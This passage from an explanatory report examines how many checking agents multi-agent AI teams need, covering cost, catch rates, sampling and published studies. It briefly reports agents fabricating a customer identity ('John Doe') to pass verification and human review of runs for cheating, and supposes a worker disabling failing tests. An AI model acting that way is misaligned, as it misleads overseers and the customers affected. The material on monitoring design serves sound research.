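# How many checking agents a team of AI agents needs

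## What checking agents do and how their ratio to workers is counted

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that work towards a common goal, often in parallel. An agent is a large language model plus the software around it, which together run a loop of planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the result. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, count a system as an agent only if it has this loop. Some of the largest published examples come from programming. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes hundreds of agents at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, that spent close to a week writing a web browser of over a million lines.

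People cannot read code at that pace, so designers often have some agents check what the others produce. These checking agents cost money, but with too few of them, work waits in a queue or goes out unchecked. No single ratio of checking agents to working agents suits every team, because the right number depends on how often the workers make mistakes, how long a check takes, how much of the work is checked, and how much harm a missed mistake does.

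### Workers, checkers and orchestrators

A worker produces the output or takes the actions that the system exists for. A checker examines other agents' work and produces only a verdict, sometimes with reasons. The job can be very narrow. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), a method for training teams of agents, the checker is told to go through the latest solution step by step and end with either "approve" or "reject". An orchestrator splits the goal into tasks, assigns them, and decides what happens after a verdict.

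Published systems use other names for these roles. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a planner, a generator and an evaluator. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four modules. A planner breaks a task into subtasks and writes the tests that each result must pass, an executor attempts each subtask, and a verifier applies the tests. A coordinator sends failed work back, by default for up to three attempts, then asks the planner for a new plan.

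It is not always clear which agents are checkers. An orchestrator that reads results before assigning the next task does some checking, and in Cursor's browser project a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the work should continue. An agent counts as a checker only if checking is its whole job. Compilers and test suites also reject faulty work, which leaves less for the checkers to do, but they are not counted because they are not agents. *VReAct* (2026), a design for building verification into agents, calls such a program a gate. A gate needs no model call and gives the same answer every time, but it misses any error its rule does not cover.

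The same design requires verdicts to be binding. When a checker rejects work, the controlling software stops the worker from proceeding. If verdicts are only advice, a worker may ship work despite a fault the checker found.

### Why a separate checker differs from self-review

The cheapest arrangement has no checkers, and each worker rereads its own output. According to InfoQ (2026), agents often overrate their own results, particularly on matters of taste such as design. The article quotes Anthropic's Prithvi Rajasekaran, who calls separating the worker from the judge "a strong lever" against this.

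In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) isolated one possible cause. Tsui put the same error either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, kept everything else the same, and compared how often the model still reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is one minus the ratio of the first accuracy to the second, so 0 means no difference and 1 means the model never recovers from an error in its own reply. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, so these models mostly failed to correct errors in their own replies that they could correct in the user's message.

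Two of Tsui's other results weaken this case for separate checkers. Appending the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, without a second agent. And when Tsui took real errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two arrangements more directly. The same model reviewed 30 pieces of code and text containing 150 planted errors, either in the session that had produced them or in a fresh one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are real, was 28.6% in the fresh session and 27.1% in the original, a difference that could be due to chance. The fresh reviewer also lacked the original request, so the session was not the only thing that changed, and Song could not fully verify the records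 behind either score. Still, a fresh copy of the same model does not seem to be much of a safeguard by itself.

The evidence available to the checker probably matters more. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works where reliable external feedback is available. Meiklejohn (2026) argues in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* that running code, or looking at a screenshot of the page it draws, is a stronger check than rereading the code. Meiklejohn ranks a worker that checks itself this way level with a separate checker that only rereads. The ranking is a judgement, not a measurement, but the results of Xu and colleagues fit it reasonably well. When they added a separate verifier with generic instructions to a team made up of a planner and executors, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 57.2% to 87.0%, but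 accuracy on a set of hard programming tasks stayed at 28.38%. Programming accuracy reached 40.54% when the verifier used tests that the planner wrote for each subtask, though that version also passed data between agents in a stricter format.

Unlike self-review, a dedicated checker has its own instructions, context and budget. The designer can also run it on a different model, give it tools the worker lacks, measure its errors separately from the worker's, and hold back an output until the checker approves it.

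### When the check takes place

In a check before an action, the worker proposes a command, the surrounding software holds it, and a checker allows or refuses it. Reid and colleagues mention approval checkpoints of this sort. This kind of check suits actions that nobody can undo, such as making a payment or deleting a database. Its drawbacks are that the worker has to wait each time and that the checker sees the proposed command but not its effects.

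A check on finished output comes after the work and before anyone relies on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun, a JavaScript toolkit that Anthropic owns, was converted from one programming language to another. Sixteen Claude instances worked on each of four working copies of the code. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, every commit (a saved set of changes) went through two adversarial reviews before it entered the code. The instances were told not to run slow commands, including the build tool. When the 535,496 lines had been converted, nothing compiled, and there were about 1,600 compiler errors to fix. Some of these errors are natural when files depend on others that do not exist yet, but they also show the limit of checking code only by reading it.

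Later review works from the record of what agents did. It doesn't delay their work, and it can reveal patterns that no single output shows, but it comes too late to prevent problems. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes a later Cursor experiment in which agents rebuilt the SQLite database from its manual. After each run, people checked the code and the run by hand for cheating and shortcuts. Logs can also be incomplete. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) points out that a recorded run may omit evidence about the final state of the system, and proposes that the checker inspect files and run tests directly.

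When a checker runs does not determine how much it sees. Cursor tried some reviewers with the worker's full transcript, some with only its output, and some with only the codebase. According to Lin, no single type of reviewer caught everything, but he gives no catch rates.

### Coverage, catch rate and false alarm rate

Three quantities describe what a group of checkers achieves:

- Coverage = outputs examined ÷ outputs produced.
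- Catch rate = faulty outputs flagged ÷ faulty outputs examined.
- False alarm rate = sound outputs flagged ÷ sound outputs examined.

If the checkers pick outputs at random, the share of all faults they catch is coverage times catch rate. A checker that reviews half the outputs and has a catch rate of 80% therefore catches 40% of the faults.

A numerical example makes the later decisions easier to follow. All its figures are invented for illustration. One hundred coding agents each finish 2 outputs an hour, and 5% of outputs are faulty. A check takes 10 minutes, the catch rate is 80%, and the false alarm rate is 5%. With full coverage, one hour looks like this:

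| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound outputs | 9.5 | 180.5 | 190 |
| All outputs | 17.5 | 182.5 | 200 |

The checkers catch 8 of the 10 faults, which lowers the share of faulty outputs from 5% before checking to about 1.1% among those that pass. More than half of the flags (9.5 of 17.5) are wrong, even though the checkers flag only one sound output in twenty, because sound outputs are much more common than faulty ones.

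For simplicity, the example assumes that every output is either clearly sound or clearly faulty, that one checker examines each output once, that flagged work is not checked again, and that the rates stay the same however many agents run. The 80% catch rate may be generous. In Song's experiment, two reviews by different models together matched 56.7% of the planted errors. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Song counted individual errors, with five in each piece, and a checker can correctly flag an output after finding only one.

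Anyone putting published rates into such a table should first check how they were defined. Xu and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a missed fault (a faulty output that the verifier passed), not a false alarm. They also seem to divide by all tasks instead of by faulty ones. For the generic verifier on hard programming tasks, they report 71.62% false positives and 28.38% accuracy. These add up to 100%, so the verifier appears to have approved every wrong final answer.

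### Counting the ratio by agents, calls, tokens or cost

The checking ratio is the amount of checking per unit of work, so its value depends on the unit chosen. The earlier example can be extended with more figures, invented only for this comparison. A worker needs 40 model calls and 1.2 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) to produce one output. A check needs 8 calls and 200,000 tokens. The workers' model costs $1 per million tokens, and the checkers' model costs $6.

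| Unit, over one hour | Workers | Checkers | Checkers per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents busy on average | 100 | about 33 | 0.33 |
| Model calls | 8,000 | 1,600 | 0.20 |
| Tokens | 240 million | 40 million | 0.17 |
| Cost | $240 | $240 | 1.00 |

By tokens, checking is a small addition to the work. By cost, it doubles the bill.

The ratios diverge just as widely in real systems, though the clearest figures are for roles other than checking. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) found that OWL, which has a one-to-one ratio by headcount, used 92.8% of its tokens in one agent and 7.2% in the other on software development. In one of Cursor's SQLite runs, the planner produced a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the cost. Prices can also change a cost ratio when the number of checkers stays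 the same. Cursor's workers cost $9,373 in a run with one expensive model and $411 in a run with a cheap one, so the same checking bill would have been about 23 times as large relative to worker cost in the second run.

Cost can also be out of proportion to token count within a single model. Each call sends the conversation so far back to the model, and as *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, caching makes that repeated text cheaper without reducing the number of tokens processed. Token shares by stage can't be used as shares by role. In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2026) found that code review used 59.4% of the tokens in one simulated software company, but that stage includes the programmer's replies to the reviewer. Designers who want a ratio by cost need to record spending by both role and stage, which *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) treats as a precondition for optimising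 such systems.

Counting calls can also mislead, because some checks don't call a model. On hard programming tasks, the system of Xu and colleagues averaged 14.15 checks written in Python and 2.41 in ordinary language per task. Only the ordinary-language checks need a language model to judge the result.

Each unit is useful for a different purpose. Cost matters when deciding whether to check at all. The number of busy agents shows whether checking can keep up with the workers. Calls and tokens matter where a provider limits them.

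### Why headcount means less for AI agents

Headcount is a fair measure of reviewing capacity in an office, but less so in a team of agents. A human reviewer works roughly the same hours each week, takes months to hire and draws a salary on quiet days. Software can start a checking agent when an output arrives and end it when the check is done, and an agent that makes no model calls uses no tokens.

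The same checking can therefore produce very different headcounts. In the example, a designer could keep a few dozen checkers running, each taking outputs from many workers in turn, or have the system start a new checker for each of the 200 outputs an hour. Both designs have about one checker for every three workers if we count the agents running at one moment. But if we count the agents started in the hour, the second design has two checkers for every worker.

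The number of agents in a system can depend on how one counts them. The verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* consists of six model roles that keep no memory between calls, under an ordinary program that computes the verdict, so one could count it as one checker or six. The number of workers can also change during a run. Cursor's planners start more planners as a task requires, and in one SQLite run that the team paused within two hours, 1,173 different agents touched the same file.

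Bun's rule of two reviews per commit avoids the difficulty because it sets the amount of checking per output, not the number of reviewers. That number still determines how long work waits for review. Cursor initially had an integrator role to control quality and settle conflicts between workers, but dropped it because, according to Lin, it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

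## Deciding whether dedicated checkers are worth their cost

Dedicated checkers are worth their cost only if they improve the results more than the same money would if spent on more workers, a better model, or more time on each task. Evidence that checkers find faults is not enough to show this.

### Comparing designs at the same total budget

A fair test compares the finished work of a single agent, a team without checkers, and a team with them, all given the same tasks, tools and total budget. The checked team's budget has to cover everything its checkers cause, including extra messages and redoing rejected work. The comparison includes the faults that the checkers missed.

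In the numerical example, full checking raises the hourly cost from $240 to $480. Suppose the workers redo each of the 17.5 flagged outputs once, at $1.20 each, and nobody checks the redone outputs, 5% of which are faulty. The rework adds $21, so the checked team costs $501 an hour. It delivers about 2.9 faulty outputs (2 that the checkers missed and 0.9 from the rework), or 1.4% of the 200 outputs.

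The share of faulty outputs fell from 5% to 1.4%, but the checked team spent more than twice as much. For a fair comparison, the unchecked workers should get the same $501, or about $2.50 per output instead of $1.20, which they could spend on a stronger model or more tests. The checkers are worth their cost only if the workers would still deliver more than 1.4% faulty outputs with that budget.

Extra computing often improves results without any change in organisation, so a comparison between setups with unequal computing can't show whether checkers are worth their cost. Zou (2026), in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together*, tested teams whose agents challenge and repair each other's reasoning. Over five mathematics and physics benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), the teams averaged 66.7% and their strongest member 48.8%. With as much computing as the whole team, that member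 reached 58.7% alone. Extra computing alone therefore achieved more than half of the apparent gain. The remaining 8 points are decent evidence for this way of working together, but not for dedicated checkers, because the agents also built on each other's ideas.

A recent result is more striking but harder to interpret. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tried three ways of organising agents on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. All the agents used GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 35% of the problems, a team of four solved 57%, and an organisation that worked in phases solved 78%. It first explored alternative lines of reasoning, then had a team check each promising answer.

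These headline figures don't include how much computing each arrangement used, so they don't establish a gain at equal computing budgets. Even with equal budgets, the gain could not be credited to checking alone, because the phased organisation also searched differently. Lattimer and colleagues describe how a simple system gets stuck on one line of reasoning, and wider exploration might fix that without any checkers. The sample is also small, so the rise from 57% to 78% is only 5 more problems out of 23. A better test of the checking would keep the exploration phase, remove the checking team, and use the computing saved for more exploration.

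Anthropic also changed several things at once when it set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid. Comparing this setup with independent agents could show whether the whole arrangement works, but not what the arbiter contributes. Comparing two designs that differ by one agent is more informative, and *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends this approach for judging what an extra agent adds.

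### How errors spread with and without a coordinator

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, testing 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. Two of the teams are especially relevant to checking. In an independent team, the agents work alone and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work, cross-checks the agents' reasoning and combines the results.

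The table gives the average percentage of tasks each design completed. A few figures are approximate because they come from reported percentage changes, and the last row is a simple average of the rows above.

| Type of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 32 |
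| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 |
| Fixing software issues | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| Command-line tasks | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Average | 46 | 38 | 44 |

The centralised team did better than the independent team on five of the six benchmarks, but it clearly beat the single agent only on financial analysis. Financial questions split naturally into parts, such as company filings and news, that agents can research at the same time. Crafting an item in Minecraft, by contrast, is a short sequence of steps, and when an orchestrator divided one such job among three agents, two of them did nothing useful.

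Kim and colleagues report "error amplification" of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones, where a single agent counts as 1. These figures estimate, from records of the tokens used, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers a team gives. When they divided the share of tasks that a team failed by the share that a single agent failed, the result was only about 1.1 to 1.3. They also found no significant effect of error amplification on success once their statistical model accounted for the other measures of coordination.

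On average, factual error rates were 22.7% lower than a single agent's in teams whose members or orchestrator cross-checked the work, and 4.6% higher in teams whose agents worked independently. The largest reduction was 31.4%, in financial analysis, where numerical outputs are easier to verify. Cross-checking therefore seems to reduce errors. However, the orchestrator also planned and combined the work, so it was not a dedicated checker, and the experiment had no orchestrator that did those jobs without checking.

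It is also unclear whether the single agent and the teams had equal budgets. Kim and colleagues gave the single agent more rounds of reasoning to make up for the teams' parallel work, and they say that every design had the same token budget, averaging 4,800 per trial. But they also report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent, and that the single agent had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team. Those two designs succeeded about equally often, so with equal tokens their success per token would have been nearly the same. If the teams did use more computing, their failure to beat a single agent on most tasks is stronger evidence against them, and their gain on financial analysis is weaker evidence for them.

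Teams use so much compute partly because their members talk to each other. Across the designs, total turns grew roughly as 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents, so doubling a large team would more than triple its turns. Kim and colleagues conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team exceeds three or four members. That limit need not apply to checkers, because a checker that returns one verdict to one worker adds far fewer messages than an agent that joins a group discussion.

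Their best-supported finding is that coordination helps little or not at all once a single agent can complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is for teams in general and comes from only six benchmarks. A team that completes 95% of its tasks could still need checkers if each failure does serious damage.

### When review makes good answers worse

A high success rate also makes review riskier, because more of the answers under review are already right. Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Do More Agents Help?*, which compares six published team designs with a single agent, all using GPT-4.1 and the same tools. They ran the comparison three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks in reasoning, programming and following instructions.

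EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it goes, was the only team to outscore the single agent overall. It scored 79.7% against the single agent's 76.7% and used 1.27 times as many tokens. LLM-Debate, in which agents argue over candidate answers, scored 74.7% with 1.39 times as many tokens as the single agent. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss the answer, scored 74.9% with 4.34 times as many. The other three teams scored between 67.9% and 69.3%, but they used less than half as many tokens as the single agent.

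The teams used different amounts of computing, because Fu and colleagues limited the steps in each run of the underlying agent but let each team decide how many runs to make. The two teams built around discussion used more computing and still did worse, which strengthens the result. The comparison with the three low-compute teams is inconclusive, because they might have caught up with more computing.

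In one ChatEval run on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 problems. The discussion corrected 6 wrong answers but made 36 right answers wrong. A single agent already scored 94% on this benchmark, so most of the answers that discussion could change were already right.

The balance is easy to express. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and *w* the share of right answers that it spoils. Review improves accuracy only if

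(1 − a) × r > a × w.

If 45% of first answers are right, review can help even when the repair rate is slightly lower than the spoiling rate. If 90% are right, the repair rate has to be more than nine times the spoiling rate. This may partly explain why teams gain so little where a single agent does well.

It also favours checkers that only return verdicts over reviewers that rewrite the work. In the numerical example, a false alarm sends a sound output back to a worker, who produces a faulty replacement 5% of the time. With a 5% false alarm rate, the process spoils only 0.25% of sound outputs. A reviewer that rewrote the output could do much more damage with each mistake.

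The same ChatEval team beat the single agent by 85.3% to 63.1% on IFEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 4.4% against the single agent's 48.9%. An agent can often see whether a text meets a stated instruction, but judging a long mathematical argument may be almost as hard as producing it. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

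### The cost of checking each action

A checker's verdict is useful only if the worker can act on it. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agents could change bookings and orders, but first had to verify the customer's identity and get explicit approval for changes they couldn't undo. A second model played the customer.

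The unchecked design was a single agent whose actions took effect immediately. The first checked design added a planner and a verifier that examined every proposed action. The second also gave the verifier the written safety rules. After a rejection, the agent could revise its proposal, up to three attempts in all. If the verifier rejected all three, the system carried out the last one anyway. The same small model, either GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B, filled every role except the customer.

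The checked designs made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Tokens rose faster than calls because the messages from planning and checking made each later prompt longer. Some of the extra calls and tokens came from the planner, so checking alone accounts for only part of these increases.

Adding a verifier changed task success by at most 3.4 percentage points in either direction. GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7% of airline tasks unchecked and 23.3% with the rule-based verifier. Safe success, meaning that the agent completed the task without breaking any safety rule, stayed very low and never exceeded 0.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. Safe success improved most clearly for GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, rising from 0.7% to 5.3% with the general verifier and to 4.7% with the rule-based one.

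Sah and colleagues report that the verifiers were good at spotting violations, stopping up to 94% of proposals that broke the rules, but that the agents were bad at recovering from a rejection. Some of their other figures don't fit this account well. The three-attempt limit forced through an action in only 28 of 1,980 checked episodes, and only one of those 28 succeeded. Most of the unsafe successes therefore seem to have come from actions that the verifier approved. Poor recovery is also hard to separate from poor performance in general. Episodes with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither.

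Many of the violations involved made-up information. In one unchecked episode, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. A language model reading the proposed action may not detect that the agent made up the name. Sah and colleagues suggest a program that rejects any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result, which amounts to a gate.

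The unchecked agent had a smaller token budget, so this experiment doesn't show how well it could have done with an equal one. More turns alone would probably not have helped much. In a separate test on shop tasks, raising GPT-OSS-20B's limit from 15 turns to 30 increased its success rate from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising the limit to 80 brought no further improvement.

Whether the verifier was worth its extra tokens also depends on what the designer counts. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the percentages work out to 1 safe success in 150 episodes without checking and 8 in 150 with the general verifier. That is roughly 8.7 million tokens per safe success without checking and 2.4 million with it, which favors the verifier, although counts this small could easily change in another run. On shop tasks, the same calculation favors no checking, at about 2.0 million tokens compared with 2.6 million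 with the verifier.

### Spending the budget on more attempts

Where tasks have a single correct answer, the obvious rival to checking is to attempt each task several times and take the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this kind of majority vote with a checker that scored each attempt and selected the best one. They measured computing cost as

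C = S × (1 + λV),

where *S* is the number of attempts, *V* is the number of checks on each attempt, and λ is the length of a check divided by the length of an attempt. In their main experiment a check could be twice as long as an attempt, so λ was 2. Checking one attempt 32 times therefore cost as much as making 64 more attempts.

Whether the checker beats the vote depends on whether the comparison counts the computing the checker uses. With the same number of attempts, the checker did better than the vote, and it matched the vote's accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. With the same amount of computing, the vote did better when that amount was small. The checker needed 8 times as much computing to match the vote, and 128 times as much to beat the vote's best result by 3.8%.

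More attempts are therefore the better choice when the budget is small and the most common answer is already right. Gains from voting levelled off at around 128 attempts, because further attempts mostly repeat the same distribution of answers. If the most common answer is wrong, more votes won't fix it, but a good checker can still pick out a rare correct attempt. This fits the finding that checking helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%.

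Even when the computing budget is already large, most of any increase should go into more attempts. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of attempts rises 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the best number of checks per attempt. A checker with special training in checking needed much less computing to reach the same accuracy as one without that training.

These experiments mostly used small models on mathematics problems, and their checkers read the reasoning without running any tests. A checker that can run a program may need only one short check where these checkers needed 32 long ones. Voting works when a program can tell that two answers are the same, as with numbers, but two good pieces of software are rarely identical. Voting also requires several attempts at the same task, which an agent can't make when the task is a payment.

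In the numerical example, one check costs as much as one output, so λ is 1 by cost and a checked output costs as much as two unchecked attempts. With only two attempts, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement. But if the attempts differ, at least one is wrong, and the system can send that task to a checker.

### Which team failures a checker can catch

Some failures do not appear in any single output, so checking outputs individually won't catch them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 ways teams fail. Kim and colleagues use the taxonomy's three groups: failures of specification, misalignment between agents, and failures of verification.

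Specification failures begin with the instructions or the team's design. A checker needs the user's original request to catch output that doesn't fulfil it. If it has only the orchestrator's faulty version of the task, it will approve work that follows the wrong instructions. It also can't recover money wasted on a bad division of labour. In the Minecraft example, using three agents to craft one item would have been expensive even if each had done its part correctly.

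Misalignment between agents includes lost information, conflicting assumptions and duplicated work. Each worker's output may look sound by itself. A checker has to see several outputs together, or the combined result, to notice that they do not fit. Kim and colleagues' figures for different kinds of error are consistent with this:

| Kind of error | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
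| Leaving out information established earlier | 24.1% | 8.3% |
| Contradicting itself | 16.8% | 9.1% |
| Accumulating numerical mistakes | 23.2% | 18.3% |
| Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents | 0% | 1.8% |

The centralised team made far fewer omissions, probably because its orchestrator saw all the parts. It reduced numerical mistakes much less, and a program that repeats the calculation would probably catch more of them. Coordination also introduced a new kind of failure. It was rare, but its rate rose to 12.4% in the hybrid teams, which had both an orchestrator and direct messages between workers.

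Verification fails when checks are missing, incomplete or wrong. Adding a checker fixes only the missing checks, so these failures are a weaker reason to add one than they seem. If the new checker approves nearly everything, as Xu and colleagues' generic verifier did on hard programming tasks, the team pays for the check and still ships the faults.

### Conditions that favour dedicated checkers

A designer can find the break-even cost of a delivered fault by dividing the extra cost of checking by the number of faults it removes. In the numerical example, checking and redoing cost $261 and remove about 7.1 faults an hour, so checking pays for itself if a delivered fault costs more than about $37. Each of the other rows changes one assumption.

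| Assumptions | Extra cost per hour | Faults removed per hour | Break-even cost of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $261 | 7.1 | $37 |
| 1% of outputs are faulty, not 5% | $254 | 1.5 | $171 |
| Catch rate is 40%, not 80% | $256 | 3.3 | $77 |
| A check costs $0.20, not $1.20 | $61 | 7.1 | $9 |

Better workers make checking harder to justify, because the team pays for nearly as many checks but removes fewer faults. The last row shows the result if checkers using the workers' cheaper model still catch 80% of faults, which is optimistic. Because the table compares checking only with doing nothing, a designer should still ask whether a stronger model, a test suite or repeated attempts would remove faults for less.

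The simplest reason to pay for a checker is that a fault could do serious harm. At $37 per fault, checking makes sense for a change that could take a payment system offline, but little sense for a draft that a person will read anyway. Checking is also worthwhile when an action is irreversible, because the team can't repair the damage later or vote among several attempts.

The checker must also be able to recognise good work. Zou found that teams improved most on benchmarks where the agents could tell correct reasoning from incorrect. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between this ability and the team's improvement over its strongest member was 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Eight benchmarks is a small sample, but the result agrees with the strong effect of checking on explicit instructions and financial figures. If a task's faults are as hard to see as to avoid, a checker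 will probably struggle as much as the worker.

A checker is more useful when it has something the worker lacked, such as test results or a view of several workers' outputs. Without such an advantage, giving the checker's budget to the worker might do just as well. If a fixed rule can catch the fault, as with invented customer names, a gate that applies the rule uses fewer resources and lets the checkers concentrate on errors that need judgement.

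Finally, a rejection leads to good work only if someone can then complete the task correctly. The break-even figures assume that a worker who redoes a rejected task succeeds 95% of the time, but rejected tasks are likely to be harder than average. If workers keep failing them, the checker only prevents harm. That may be enough for a dangerous action, where stopping is better than continuing. For ordinary output, the designer also needs a stronger worker or a person to take over, and should include that cost in the test.

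## Choosing how much work to check and which outputs to check first

A team with checking agents doesn't have to check every output. Some outputs are more likely to be faulty, and some faults do more harm, so checking one output can be worth much more than checking another.

### When a check pays for itself

A single check is worth its cost if

q × d × L > c,

where *q* is the probability that the output is faulty, *d* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss that the team avoids by catching the fault, and *c* is the cost of the check. In the numerical example, *q* is 5% and *d* is 80%, so 4% of checks catch a fault. A $1 check would pay for itself if a fault cost more than $25. The example's checks cost $1.20, which raises the threshold to $30.

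The earlier break-even figure for the same team was $37 because it also counted rework and the faults that rework introduces. The difference is small only because rework is cheap. If each flag instead took $10 of a person's time, the threshold would be about $52, even without repeat faults.

The loss a check avoids can be much smaller than the harm the fault could do. If a test suite would find the same fault an hour later, the checker prevents only an hour's delay. If the worker has already sent an incorrect payment, flagging it may not prevent any of the loss.

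If every output carried the same risk, the rule would be to check either all of them or none. Checking only some makes sense mainly because the risk differs between outputs. For a change that would cost $100 if it failed, a $1.20 check pays off when the chance of a fault is above 1.5%. For a draft where a fault costs $10, the chance has to be above 15%. A designer can therefore check all of one kind of work and almost none of another, even when the same workers produce both.

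### What a random sample can find

Suppose the team can afford to check 30% of outputs and picks them at random. They then catch any particular fault with a probability of 24%. If there are *m* independent faults, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − pd)^m,

where *p* is coverage. The term in brackets is the chance of missing one fault, and raising it to the power *m* gives the chance of missing them all.

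| Number of faults | 10% coverage | 30% coverage | 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 24% | 80% |
| 3 | 22% | 56% | 99% |
| 10 | 57% | 94% | over 99% |
| 30 | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

Sampling is therefore much better at finding repeated problems than at stopping single disasters. If a worker keeps disabling failing tests, a 30% sample will on average catch it at about the fourth occurrence. The team can then search for the other cases, perhaps with a simple program. But if a worker deletes a customer database once, a 24% chance of catching it is poor protection. Such actions need a check every time, preferably by a checker with a catch rate above 80%.

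*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to audits of companies that handle personal data. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls, with an 80% chance of noticing a deficiency, catches a given deficiency 32% of the time in one audit and 68.6% of the time over three annual audits. The book advises raising the detection rate or choosing the controls better rather than adding auditors. The formula alone doesn't support that preference, because it multiplies coverage by detection rate, so raising either by a tenth has the same effect. The advice depends on automated compliance checks being nearly free. With AI checkers, adding checks may be cheaper than improving detection, since more checks by the same model are easy to buy and a better checker may need a much more expensive model.

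The formula also assumes that each miss is independent of the others, which is least likely to be true of habits. Suppose the checker has an 80% catch rate because it always recognises four equally common kinds of fault and never recognises a fifth. If a worker repeats one of the four familiar faults ten times, a 30% sample has a 97% chance of catching it. If the worker repeats the unfamiliar one, the chance is zero. The average across the five kinds is 78%, compared with the 94% the formula gives, and neither more repetitions nor more checkers with the same blind spot can raise it above 80%.

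### Ranking outputs by risk

The same number of checks catches more faults if the team has some idea where the faults are. In the example, 30% coverage means 60 checks an hour, at a cost of $72. Suppose, again for illustration, that a ranking puts 60% of the faulty outputs in the riskiest 30% of the work.

| Result of 60 checks | Random | Risk-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs examined | 3 | 6 |
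| Faults caught | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Sound outputs flagged | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Checking cost per fault caught | $30 | $15 |

The ranked checks catch twice as many faults as random checks for the same money. Almost two-thirds of their flags are right, compared with less than half for random checks.

Ranking also makes it easier to see where to stop checking. Among the riskiest 60 outputs, 10% are faulty, so a check is worthwhile if a fault costs more than $15. Among the other 140, only 2.9% are faulty, so a check is worthwhile only if a fault costs more than about $53. Suppose a fault costs $40. Checking only the riskiest 60 prevents $192 of losses an hour for $72, a net gain of $120. Checking all 200 prevents $320 of losses for $240, a net gain of only $80. A designer who looks only at the average value of a check would miss this difference, because the average check still prevents more in losses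 than it costs.

A team should rank outputs by the product of fault probability, catch rate and loss. A change to payment code might have a 1% chance of a fault that costs $5,000, while a draft has a 20% chance of a fault that costs $10. At an 80% catch rate, a check is worth $40 on the payment code and $1.60 on the draft, although the draft is twenty times as likely to be faulty. An output should also rank low if the available checker can't recognise its likely faults, however dangerous they are, because it needs a different kind of check.

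A bad ranking is hard to notice, because if it rates some type of work as safe, nobody checks that work or finds its faults. The team can guard against this by choosing some outputs to check at random. If the team in the example used 10 of its 60 checks on outputs picked at random from the rest, and faults were spread evenly within each group, it would catch about 4.3 faults an hour instead of 4.8, but it would learn how often the outputs rated safe are faulty.

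### Whether checking deters faults

The calculations so far treat the fault rate as fixed. Among people, inspection can also prevent offences, because someone who expects an inspection may not take the risk. Economists study this with the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes it as a game between a citizen, who chooses whether to commit a crime, and an inspector, who chooses whether to inspect.

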